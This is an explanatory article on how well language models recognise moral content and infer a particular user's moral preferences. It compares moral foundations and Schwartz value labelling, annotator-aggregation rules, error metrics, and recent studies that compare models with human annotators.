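# How reliably language models recognise a user's moral preferences and the content that matches them

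## What recognising a user's moral preferences involves

A moral preference is a particular person's view of what is right, wrong or worth protecting, which they expect content or actions to respect. Large language models, or models for short, now run many of the assistants and filters through which people get what they read. Some work as agents, which use tools to act for a user, such as by searching, sorting a feed or buying things. To do any of this acceptably, a model needs some grasp of what its user finds wrong. Suppose a user asks an assistant to hide posts that are cruel to animals, and three posts arrive. The first is an exposé of a pig farm, with pictures of injured sows and a caption condemning the owner. The second shows a hunter grinning beside a dead stag. The third is a joke about a cat in a washing machine.

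All three posts are about harm to animals, so a filter that went by topic would hide them all, which the user may not want. The exposé is an attack on cruelty, and a user who hates cruelty might be glad to read it. But a user who cannot bear to look at injured animals would find it the worst of the three. Only someone who thinks hunting is cruel would call the hunting photograph cruel, and many people who are fond of animals do not think so. Whether the joke is cruel depends a lot on how it is told. The request was probably about stance, meaning the author's attitude towards the topic, but the word "cruel" does not settle which posts it covers.

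Handling the posts well takes three abilities. Reading moral content means working out what an author praises, blames or laughs off. The farm caption is an accusation, the hunter is boasting, and the joke may mock either the cat or a careless owner. Inferring the preference means filling in what the request left open. The user never mentioned hunting, so the model has to look for other evidence, such as posts the user hid last month or a fond remark about a family hunting trip, or else ask. Researchers call this an unstated preference, meaning one the user holds but has not expressed. Matching means deciding whether this user would object to a given post.

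A model can have one of these abilities and lack another. It might correctly describe the exposé as an attack on cruelty but still hide it because the request contained the word "cruel". It might recognise the hunter's pride but assume that everyone who dislikes cruelty also dislikes hunting. So a high score on recognising moral content is not in itself evidence that a model can filter for a particular person. Matching content to a user depends on that user's verdict, which can differ from the average reader's. Matching also differs from sycophancy, which means siding with or flattering the user where an independent judgement would not.

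### Two schemes for labelling moral content

To test how well a model recognises moral content, researchers need a vocabulary for that content, and they usually borrow one from psychology. The most common choice is moral foundations theory. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) traces the theory to a 2004 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph. According to the theory, moral judgements grow out of a few innate intuitions that each culture shapes differently. The theory gives each intuition an evolutionary origin, such as protecting one's own children for care and avoiding disease for sanctity. Other things can trigger the same intuitions today, and the survey's list of modern triggers for care includes baby seals.

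The original theory has five foundations. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, illustrate each with a short post:

| Foundation | What it concerns | Example post |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering, and kindness to those who suffer | "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" |
| Fairness | Justice, rights and honest dealing | "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income" |
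| Loyalty | Duties to family, group or nation | "Stand with our troops - they sacrifice everything for our freedom" |
| Authority | Respect for legitimate authority and for tradition | "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation" |
| Sanctity | Purity, and disgust at what defiles | "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption" |

The foundations also apply outside politics. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a collection of everyday social rules, puts copying in an exam under fairness and a cheerleader who boos her own team under loyalty. Cruelty to animals belongs under care. Respondents to the standard questionnaire on people's foundations rate how far they agree that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do. *Moral sensitivity in business* reproduces part of this questionnaire.

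Real posts are often harder to label than the ones in the table. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) includes the guide given to the people who labelled its 16,123 Reddit comments, and much of it deals with awkward cases. A fan who promises to stand by a team whether it wins or loses 10–0 is expressing loyalty without using any moral word. Someone who posts about having fries with a drink and adds the hashtag "#Equality" is not expressing a concern for equality. When a writer calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible", a reader needs to know about the writer to tell which foundation is behind the condemnation. A civil rights campaigner would probably have equality in mind, and a conservative Christian perhaps purity (another name for sanctity).

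A foundation label does not show a post's stance either. The Reddit guide covers which moral concern a comment raises and is not designed to separate praise from condemnation, so a post that celebrates an animal rescue and a post that attacks a pig farm both count as care. An older collection of tweets did use separate labels for care and harm, but that would not help much here, because "harm" marks a complaint about harm, which the exposé contains and the hunter's photograph does not. The photograph may carry no moral label, unless its caption invokes respect for tradition by mentioning three generations of family hunters. A filter that hid every post labelled "care" would remove the exposé and leave the stag and the cat in the feed.

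Psychologists dispute the theory itself. Zangari and colleagues cite questionnaire studies that found the same five factors in a range of cultures, but *Remapping the foundations of morality* reports that existing statistical models of that questionnaire fit the data poorly. In *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, Deutchman and Yang (2026) call the evidence for five foundations mixed, though they see broad agreement that people treat moral domains differently and give them different weight. *The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning* also presents a rival theory, dyadic morality, in which harm underlies every moral violation. The list of foundations has changed too. Trager and colleagues follow a revision that splits fairness into equality (similar outcomes for everyone) and proportionality (rewards that match a person's contribution). For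 labelling text, whether people can tell the foundations apart matters much more than whether the foundations are innate, because categories that are hard to distinguish produce unreliable labels.

The other scheme comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who set out to find values that people in every society would recognise. A value here is a broad goal that guides someone across many situations and can matter more or less to them. The current version lists 19 values. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019), which Schwartz co-wrote, pairs each value with a definition and a typical behaviour. Achievement means success by social standards, and a typical behaviour is working extra hard to impress the boss. Tradition means keeping up cultural, family or religious customs, for example by celebrating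 a religious holiday. People show tolerance, one of three values grouped under universalism, by trying to understand someone they strongly disagree with.

Schwartz places the values around a circle. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, so an act that serves one is likely to serve the other, while values on opposite sides conflict. A dangerous climb, for example, serves stimulation but reduces personal security. The circle might help in inferring unstated preferences, because a user who plainly prizes tradition probably also cares about following rules and probably cares less about novelty. However, Skimina and colleagues distinguish what matters to a person in general from what matters at a given moment, and point out that people who prize benevolence do not always behave benevolently. One liked post or one purchase is therefore weak evidence of a lasting preference.

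Values can describe texts as well as people. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a social media post expresses the attributes of each Schwartz value. One example, a post reminding readers that not all disabilities are visible, clearly expresses concern for equality and clearly has nothing to do with tradition, but whether it expresses humility depends on the reader. Under both the moral foundations and the Schwartz values, a text can carry several labels or none. The tests in *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assume this. The paper combines datasets that use the moral foundations with others that use an earlier set of ten Schwartz values.

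Both vocabularies are less specific than a user's preferences may be. None of the 19 definitions mentions animals; the closest concern the natural environment and the protection of all people. Care covers animals, but two users who care about them equally may still disagree about the stag.

### How researchers test a model

Researchers test a model by comparing its answers with those of annotators, people who read each text and mark the labels that apply. Some projects hire large numbers of people online. Trager and colleagues trained undergraduates for two months, with lectures, reading and practice rounds, and had at least three of them label every comment. The reference label is the answer that counts as correct after annotation.

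Annotators often disagree, so researchers need a rule for combining several answers into one. Trager and colleagues accept a label if at least half of a comment's annotators chose it, while other researchers accept it if even one annotator did. If one annotator in three sees care in a post, a model that answers "care" is wrong under the first rule but right under the second. Skorski and Landowska estimate the most probable label from all the answers, giving more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. Each of these rules produces one answer per text, but a test of matching needs the judgement of the particular user. Epstein and colleagues argue that for value labels there may be no single correct answer behind the individual ones.

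The simplest way to get labels from a model is to ask for them. Skorski and Landowska's prompt tells the model that it is an expert in moral psychology, names the five foundations and asks for "true" or "false" on each. This is called zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no solved examples. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also includes a few texts with their correct labels; Trager and colleagues used five. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on labelled texts, often thousands of them, which adjusts the numerical weights that determine its output. A fine-tuned model can learn the conventions of a particular group of annotators and a particular website, which is useful as long as new texts resemble the training texts. The same methods can adapt a model to one user, which is called personalisation, using examples from that user's own judgements.

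### Counting the errors

A filter makes a false negative error when it lets through a post it should have hidden, and a false positive error when it hides a post it should have shown. The false negative rate is the share of offending posts that the filter misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it hides, so the two rates have different denominators.

In an invented example, the user who dislikes cruelty to animals has a feed of 1,000 posts, 100 of which the user would judge offensive. The filter has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 16%.

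| | Offends the user | Does not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter hides it | 80 | 144 | 224 |
| Filter shows it | 20 | 756 | 776 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The filter catches 80 of the 100 offending posts, but it also hides 144 of the 900 harmless ones, or 16%. Its precision, the share of hidden posts that are offending, is therefore 80 out of 224, or about 36%. Its recall, the share of offending posts that it catches, is 80%. Many papers report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. For this filter it is about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

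Another common summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of offending posts that the filter catches and the share of harmless posts that it leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (80/100 + 756/900) = ½ × (80% + 84%) = 82%

Researchers prefer balanced accuracy to plain accuracy because a filter can score well on plain accuracy by doing nothing. A filter that never hid a post would classify 900 of the 1,000 posts correctly, giving it an accuracy of 90%. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the same as random guessing.

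The filter therefore has a balanced accuracy of 82% but a precision of 36%. Balanced accuracy gives offending and harmless posts equal weight however many there are of each, whereas precision depends heavily on how rare the offending posts are. If half the posts in the feed were offending and the two error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 83%. If only ten posts in the thousand were offending, the filter would catch eight and wrongly hide about 158 harmless ones, and precision would fall to about 5%. A user would notice the offending posts that the filter missed but might never learn about the harmless ones it hid.

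The rarity of moral content also affects how well a test result carries over to an ordinary feed. Trager and colleagues found too few moral comments on Reddit to rely on random sampling, so they added comments selected for strongly moral language. This was a reasonable choice, since a test with hardly any moral content could not measure much. But a filter with the same error rates would have lower precision on an ordinary feed, where moral posts are scarcer.

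## Three views of what the models can do

An error rate measures how often a model's answers differ from somebody's labels, so its meaning depends on how good those labels are. Researchers disagree about the quality of the labels and about what a perfect score would prove. Optimists hold that models already read moral language about as well as people do, and that the worse results come from poor tests. Sceptics say that a model can give the right answer without responding to what makes it right. Perspectivists doubt that a single right answer exists, because people can read the same text differently without any of them being mistaken. These positions overlap, and some researchers have moved between them.

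### The optimistic case

Human annotators miss some of the moral content in short posts, because it is often faint and they have to identify it without guessing at what the author meant. Cautious annotators therefore leave many borderline posts unmarked. If the reference labels reflect that caution, a model that correctly detects moral content in those posts is scored as wrong.

Skorski and Landowska argue that the usual rules for combining annotators' answers can make tests of the models less reliable. If one annotator's mark is enough to label a post as moral, a single stray mark can mislabel a neutral post, and a model that correctly treats the post as neutral is counted as missing moral content. A strict majority rule drops the subtler moral content, on which annotators disagree, so the test consists mostly of easy cases.

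The researchers' own method weights annotators by their apparent reliability and treats a language model as just another annotator. Under this method, the models did better than most of the human annotators, mainly because they missed less of the relevant content.

Finding moral language is a fairly narrow skill. Other optimists defend a broader one, moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) suspect that weak methods explain some of the recent pessimism about it. Many test sets are small or cover an arbitrary range of cases. Scoring is also a problem. Researchers can compare a model's answers with those of people recruited online, but a growing share of those people use AI to write their answers. Researchers can also have a second model do the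 scoring, but Kilov and colleagues object that this assumes the second model has the ability being tested.

They propose testing for stability instead. The researcher starts with a plainly written case, for which earlier comparisons with people suggest that models identify the right considerations. The researcher then adds morally irrelevant material, such as an unrelated chat history, and checks whether the model still lists the same considerations. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether the list is correct. Training a model to predict the next word does not guarantee that it will separate moral content from irrelevant material, so a stable list is evidence that the model is responding to the moral content. In their tests, the lists changed in length but largely kept their meaning.

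The argument has a gap, as its authors acknowledge, because a model that answered every case with the same platitudes would be perfectly stable. Some of their criticism of earlier work also counts against optimism. They object that most tests use tidy stories with obvious moral features, and such tests should make a model look more capable than it is.

A related defence concerns MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should make. Models scored poorly against these lists when they wrote open-ended analyses. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that leaving out a point does not show ignorance of it, since any coherent analysis has to be selective. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the lists themselves, the models included most of the philosophers' points. They also found that many list entries combined several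 requirements, so an answer could make the moral point and still fail on a detail. The philosophers had not written analyses to be scored in the same way, so it was unclear whether people would score higher than the models.

### Performance without competence

Suppose two filters hide exactly the same posts in a test, and so get the same score. One responds to authors who enjoy an animal's suffering, while the other responds to blood and the word "kill". Unlike the first, the second would hide a vet's photographs of an operation and miss a gloating post that contains neither blood nor the word.

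Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, centred their February 2026 paper in *Nature* on the difference between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate output, and moral competence, which is producing it because of the morally relevant considerations. The terms come from linguistics, where competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance is the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that we often explain people's performance by their competence, but that the same inference is unsafe for a language model. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that "you can perform well but not understand." He and his co-authors think competence would be the best evidence that a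 model will keep performing well when people use it widely, for instance to help allocate organs for transplant.

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that an answer that looks like moral reasoning may be a copy of it. A model's training text includes the standard test questions and much commentary on them, so a good answer to a famous dilemma may show only that the dilemma was in that text. The remedy is to write new cases that leave little to copy, such as theirs about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Brittleness is another warning sign. Models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply, which would be unlikely if moral considerations were producing the answer.

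Another obstacle is moral multidimensionality, which means that many considerations bear on a single case and affect how much the others matter. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A correct verdict on one case does not show which features produced it, so Haas and colleagues want tests that change the features one at a time. For the exposé of the pig farm, replacing the angry caption with a mocking one should change how a model describes the author's stance, but changing the breed of pig should not.

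The remaining obstacle is pluralism, which the sources explain differently. UAB Reporter attributes it to moral norms that vary between cultures and between areas of life, a problem no clever test question can fix. It suggests that an international effort to write culturally specific tests may be necessary. The anthropomorphism review attributes it to the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and may have no stable one of their own. These problems are connected in practice, because a model with users in many cultures ought to shift its standpoint from one user to another, and a tester then has to tell an appropriate shift from an arbitrary one.

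Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to avoid the problem of pluralism by requiring coherence first. Whichever values an agent is supposed to respect, its decision should stay the same when only the wording changes and should be able to change when a morally relevant fact does. They argue that unless both conditions hold, good behaviour in a test may not represent how the agent will behave in use.

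### The case against scoring verdicts alone

A verdict is the bare judgement that something is right, wrong or acceptable. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed research on the subject in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that nearly every paper tested verdicts and that most compared them with a reference answer. They think this measures the wrong thing, for two main reasons.

Researchers write the cases so that almost every sentence matters. This spares the model the hard part, which is noticing what is morally important among many ordinary details. An agent that sorts a real feed has to do that itself.

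The other reason is that reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. A reference answer then has to combine people's judgements, and different methods of combining them give different answers. The combined judgements may not even be consistent. In an invented example, three annotators consider the hunter's photograph, and all accept that a killing is cruel only if it was both painful and needless.

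| | Was the death painful? | Was it needless? | Was it cruel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator B | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator's labels are consistent. By majority vote, however, the death is painful and needless but not cruel, which contradicts the definition all the annotators share. A model that matched every majority label here would therefore be inconsistent.

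Snoswell and colleagues would test models for reasonableness instead of agreement with a reference answer. A reasonable agent avoids verdicts that no sensible person would defend, gives adequate reasons for its verdicts and treats similar cases alike. Its mistakes are understandable, so people can anticipate them and take precautions. The reasons it gives must also be the ones that led to its verdict, which none of the papers in the survey checked. Snoswell and colleagues also want to test whether a model notices when it lacks information, and whether users can steer it towards their own moral outlook within reasonable limits. Both tests matter for a user who asks a model to hide cruelty but doesn't mention hunting.

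### Researchers who changed their minds

Lazar and Kilov appear on both sides of this argument. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) was largely sceptical. It found that models did well on standard moral stories, but several fell behind people once the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review on the site of Lazar's laboratory, MINT Lab, concluded that models had learned the outputs of moral reasoning without the process behind them. The 2026 paper on moral sensitivity openly contradicts the earlier result, and Zhu and Lazar call for more doubt about the sceptics' claims.

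The researchers' estimate of how well models do changed much more than their view of what a good result proves. Zhu and Lazar say their findings do not settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons. Kilov and colleagues limit their claim to the analysis of written cases and do not extend it to conduct.

Skorski and Landowska also changed their position, on the narrower matter of detection. Their paper *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reported that prompted models missed a great deal of moral content and that fine-tuned systems did better. The following month they published the more favourable comparison with human annotators, and attributed the earlier shortfall to a reference label that counted content as moral if any one annotator had marked it. The reversal shows how much the choice of reference label can affect a result.

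### Perspectivism

Perspectivists think it is a mistake to want a single reference label, however it is built. The older practice treats annotators as imperfect detectors of a true label, so researchers average away their disagreement as noise. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that reasonable people can fully understand a labelling task and still give different answers. When that happens, there is no true label, and averaging discards information about what people value.

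Part of their argument concerns the word "bias". An annotator whose answers lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. The annotator may belong to the community that a post is about and understand a remark that everyone else has misread. Majority voting would then discard the correct answer.

How people label something also depends on what the label is for. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some annotators judged whether an outfit had certain features, and others judged whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less willing to report a violation than to report the features, presumably because a violation has consequences for someone. A filter could run into the same difference, since a person who agrees that the hunter's photograph shows cruelty might still not want it hidden.

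Epstein and colleagues apply this reasoning to Schwartz values. Readers disagree about humility in the post about invisible disabilities because they understand the value or the post differently, and neither side is necessarily wrong. On this view, a model can be accurate only for a given person, so researchers should compare its answer with each individual's label. After the team adjusted their model to a person, it agreed with that person more closely than other people did.

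A majority label can hide a model's errors about individual users. In an invented example, three users judge ten hunting posts. Two find none of the posts cruel, and the third finds all ten cruel. A model that always answers "not cruel" gets a perfect score against the majority label but is wrong about every post for the third user. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) warn that labels combined across annotators can make a model look better than it is in tests that use moral foundations. Combined labels can also make a model look worse than it is. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) cites work showing that they make it hard to tell a model's errors from disagreement among people, so some apparent errors may be answers that a reader would endorse.

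Sorting people into groups does not remove the difficulty. Fleisig and colleagues report that age, gender and education often predict annotators' answers poorly, and that more specific attitudes can predict them better. When annotators judge hate speech, for example, it helps to know whether they consider toxic content online a problem.

Perspectivists differ over how much of the disagreement between annotators to preserve. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes a weak form, which recognises that annotators differ and may weight them unequally, but still produces one label. The strong form, as *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines it, keeps the different perspectives in the model's output. Matching content to a user needs something like the strong form. That form conflicts with the approach of Skorski and Landowska, who give less weight to annotators whose answers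 fit badly with everyone else's. Their weighting removes noise if those annotators were careless, but if they hold unusual moral views, it treats those views as unreliability.

One difficulty for perspectivism is that some annotators are careless. If every answer is valid for the person who gave it, a random click is as good as a considered judgement. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including a few clear-cut items on which no attentive person could disagree, and Epstein and colleagues screened their participants with posts of that kind. Both measures make sense only if some labels are wrong. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* admits that the boundary between tasks with one right answer and tasks with several is still unclear. Sceptics about competence can also object that a model that predicts a user's verdicts may be copying surface patterns in that user's history, which is the facsimile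 problem applied to a single user.

### Where the views part

The optimists' case depends first on whether models find the same moral content as human annotators. Even if they do, sceptics could still ask whether models respond to what matters morally or to irrelevant detail. Perspectivists would ask whether a model can classify content as one particular user would, rather than whether it matches the annotators' shared label.

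A labelling test cannot show whether a model serving a user can infer moral preferences that the user has not stated. A model that tries may generalise too far, from a group to its members or from one preference to another, a risk that perspectivists have most reason to worry about. Treating the user's verdict as the standard carries the opposite risk, that the model will agree with the user where it should have judged independently. A labelling test also cannot show whether agents act on the preferences they recognise, and optimists and sceptics disagree about how far success on written cases is evidence of this.

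## Do models find the moral content that human annotators find?

The two 2025 studies by Skorski and Landowska both tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but got very different results. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, published in July, the model missed 69.5% of the Reddit comments that expressed a concern for sanctity. In the August study, it missed 7.9% of such comments from the same collection. The main difference was how the researchers decided which comments expressed sanctity.

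### The two tests

The July study used 34,987 tweets on seven topics, including Hurricane Sandy and the #MeToo movement. It also used a version of Trager and colleagues' Reddit corpus with 17,886 comments on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. The study counted a text as expressing a foundation if at least one annotator had marked that foundation. Under that rule, 9.8% of the Reddit comments expressed sanctity and 26.5% expressed care.

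The researchers prompted five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For comparison they fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model from Microsoft, on the annotators' labels. They trained it on four fifths of a collection and tested it on the rest, and they also tested it on the collection it had not seen. These are the F1 scores on Reddit, with Claude working from a simple prompt:

| Foundation | DeBERTa trained on Reddit | DeBERTa trained on Twitter | Claude Sonnet 4 |
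|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Loyalty | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sanctity | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

DeBERTa did best by a clear margin when it had trained on Reddit. Some of that lead probably comes from learning the labelling rule, which counts a comment as moral if even one annotator marks it. DeBERTa could learn this from thousands of labelled examples, while a prompted model has no comparable way to learn it. After training on tweets alone, DeBERTa only equalled Claude on care and loyalty, and its lead on the other foundations was smaller than after training on Reddit. The F1 scores are the safest basis for this comparison because the study's error rates for DeBERTa are inconsistent. For sanctity on Reddit, the study lists a miss rate of 13.1% and a recall of 56.6%, which should add up to 100%.

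In August the researchers kept both collections and added a third, with 54,867 passages from about 8,000 news articles, which 654 online workers had labelled. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and scored the human annotators in the same way. On average across the foundations, the models missed fewer of the relevant texts than people did (19.4% against 52.7%) but wrongly flagged more of the other texts (16.1% against 10.1%). The study did not include a fine-tuned system, so it is unclear whether DeBERTa would have kept its lead.

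Skorski and Landowska describe the models' false positive rates as slightly higher than people's. That is true of the overall average, but the picture changes when the published rates are averaged separately for each collection:

| Collection | Models miss | People miss | Models wrongly flag | People wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 15% | 50% | 17% | 6% |
| Twitter | 18% | 51% | 19% | 8% |
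| News | 23% | 58% | 13% | 15% |

On Reddit, the models wrongly flagged comments about three times as often as the trained coders did. The overall averages for models and people are close only because the online workers who labelled the news wrongly flagged so much of it. The largest gap was on tweets, where Claude found care in 35.8% of those that had none, compared with 6.9% for people. This gap would affect a filter against cruelty.

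### How to combine annotators who disagree

All these rates depend on a reference label, which the annotators often disagreed about. The August study measures their agreement using PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). For a yes-or-no label, it equals twice the share of answers that agree, minus one. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the annotators agree half the time, as they would by tossing coins.

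| Foundation | Reddit | Twitter | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The news workers agreed on care only about two-thirds of the time. The score of 0.83 for sanctity on Reddit means about 91% agreement, but sanctity is rare there, and two annotators who never marked it would agree perfectly. When annotators judged whether a text had any moral content, the score was only 0.34 on Twitter and 0.38 on Reddit.

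The any-annotator rule and the majority rule both just count marks. The August study instead weighted annotators by reliability, using a version of the Dawid–Skene method. For each text *i*, the probability of a label *k* is

P(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

Here zᵢ is the text's true label, and πₖ is the share of all texts that have label *k*. The term θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator *j* gives the answer yᵢⱼ when the true label is *k*. The formula multiplies these probabilities over all the annotators, then scales the results to add up to 1. The true labels and the annotators' error rates are unknown at the start, so a program searches for the values that make the whole set of answers most probable, beginning from a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong.

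In an invented example, 10% of posts are moral, and each annotator catches half of those and wrongly marks 5% of the rest as moral. Three annotators read a post, and one marks it as moral and two do not.

- If the post is moral: 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125
- If it is not: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0406
- Probability that it is moral: 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0406) ≈ 24%

A 24% probability is closer to the majority's "no" than to the "yes" of the any-annotator rule, but it leaves real doubt.

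The choice of rule can greatly change a model's score even if its answers stay the same. Suppose three of these annotators read each of 10,000 such posts, and a model really catches 90% of the moral ones and wrongly flags 15% of the others.

| Reference label | Posts counted as moral | Model's miss rate | Model's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any annotator | 2,159 | 55% | 44% |
| Majority | 565 | 19% | 20% |
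| The truth | 1,000 | 10% | 40% |

Under the any-annotator rule, stray marks cause 1,284 ordinary posts to be labelled moral, more than the 875 that are truly moral. This is why the model's miss rate is so high. The majority rule lets through few stray marks but misses half of the truly moral posts, so the model's correct answers on those posts count as false positives. The Dawid–Skene method would give results close to those in the bottom row if the annotators and the model make their errors independently.

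Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) did find low precision using the majority rule. In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, they tested several models on the Reddit comments. They excluded the French politics comments, where agreement was low, and others they considered ambiguous or unreliable, which left 5,594. GPT-4, their best model, found 67% of the comments that expressed authority, but only 19% of the comments it flagged for authority had that label. Across all five foundations, its recall was 70% and its precision 48%. This study mainly found false alarms, whereas the July study mainly found missed content, but the comparison is rough because GPT-4 is an older model than Claude Sonnet 4.

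### How much of the gap the rule explains

Mistaken marks could account for most of the sanctity labels used in July, judging by the August estimates. The average Reddit annotator is estimated to mark sanctity wrongly in 3.7% of the comments that lack it. If three such annotators read a comment without sanctity, the chance that at least one of them marks it is 1 − 0.963³, or about 11%. Under July's any-annotator rule, 9.8% of all comments were labelled as containing sanctity. Much of the sanctity that Claude "missed" in July may therefore have been marked by only one annotator. The August method treats such lone marks as probable mistakes, although some may have been a reader's considered view.

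The prompts may have differed too. The August paper prints its prompt, which asks about all five foundations at once and, according to the paper, avoids wording that would encourage or discourage flagging. The July paper compares a simple prompt with an enhanced one but prints neither. Its enhanced prompt lowered Claude's miss rate for sanctity on Reddit from 69.5% to 60.5%, a small change compared with the 62-point gap between the studies.

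Even so, Claude's answers must have differed between the two. The July error rates imply that it flagged about 14% of the Reddit comments for loyalty. In August it wrongly flagged 19.5% of the comments without loyalty and correctly flagged more than 90% of those with it, so it must have flagged at least 19.5% of all the comments. Something about the prompt or the settings made Claude flag more comments in August, so the labelling rule does not explain the whole gap.

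The form of a prompt can matter a lot. Chen and colleagues compared asking about one foundation at a time with asking about all of them together. On the Reddit comments, the combined prompt raised the F1 score for authority from 0.21 to 0.43 and for sanctity from 0.14 to 0.38. Adding definitions, worked examples or a request for reasoning did not significantly improve the results further.

Chen and colleagues think the combined prompt helps because the foundations tend to occur together, so an answer about one is a clue to the others. To check this, they again asked about one foundation at a time, but told the model its answers on the other four. The scores rose to about the level of the combined prompt. Their fine-tuned model still did better on the collections it had been trained on, while prompting did better on unfamiliar kinds of text. This fits the July results for DeBERTa and favours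 prompting for a filter that has to handle many websites.

### The tested model as an extra annotator

The August study has a complication of its own. Because each model counted as one more annotator, its answers helped to determine the labels against which the researchers scored it. In the invented example, the post with one yes and two noes had a 24% probability of being moral. If the model joins in and says yes, the calculation becomes:

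- If the post is moral: 0.0125 × 0.90 = 0.0113
- If it is not: 0.0406 × 0.15 = 0.0061
- Probability that it is moral: 0.0113 / (0.0113 + 0.0061) ≈ 65%

If the model answers no, the probability drops to about 3.5%. The model's own answer can therefore determine whether the label for a disputed post leans towards yes or no, and the label will usually match that answer.

The scores still have some value. The model's answers count towards the labels used to score it, but so do each person's, so leaving out only the model would put it at a disadvantage. A model also can't do well by flagging at random, because flags unrelated to people's marks would raise its estimated false positive rate. The weak point is that the method assumes errors are independent. If someone jokes that pizza is sacred, a hurried annotator and a model might both mark sanctity because of that one word, and the method would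 count their shared mistake as evidence that the label is correct.

The model's answer counts for more when fewer people have annotated a text. The Twitter and Reddit collections have more than three human annotations per text, but the news collection has only about 1.3. For most news passages, the method had one person's answer and the model's, and little evidence of which was wrong when they conflicted. Estimates of annotators' error rates can also rest on limited evidence. Ren and colleagues note that a few of the 23 Twitter annotators did most of the labelling, whereas each model labelled every text.

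This weakens the most impressive rankings in the August study. On the news collection, its three main models all ranked above the 96th percentile for care among several hundred annotators. The Reddit collection had only six annotators, so a model's percentile there reflects its place among seven. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick each ranked last of seven at judging whether a comment had any moral content. Claude's balanced accuracy on this question was 74%, against a human average of 75%. The models' readiness to flag moral content probably hurts them here, since a false alarm on any one foundation makes a non-moral comment count as moral.

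The project's web page, *Estimating Human vs AI Moral Competences*, places the models between the 75th and 100th percentiles across the foundations. The paper's table includes lower results, such as the 43rd percentile for two models on fairness in Reddit comments. GPT-5 mini, which appears only in the news results, was close to the human median on three of the five foundations.

Skorski and Landowska also had an independent expert review some posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert agreed with the model on most of them. In one comment, the writer berates someone for waiting a week to report a stolen cat. No annotator marked any moral content in it, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority. The care label is convincing, since the comment is plainly about the cat's welfare, but the authority label is a stretch, since it is based on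 the advice to call the police. For another comment, about a therapist who broke a confidence, Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity on the grounds that the writer treats confidentiality as sacred.

The check supports the claim that people overlook moral content. But it could not show what the models missed, because the researchers chose only posts where the models had found more moral content than people had. People also accept a label someone else has proposed more easily than they think of it unprompted.

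### Texts that divide people also divide models

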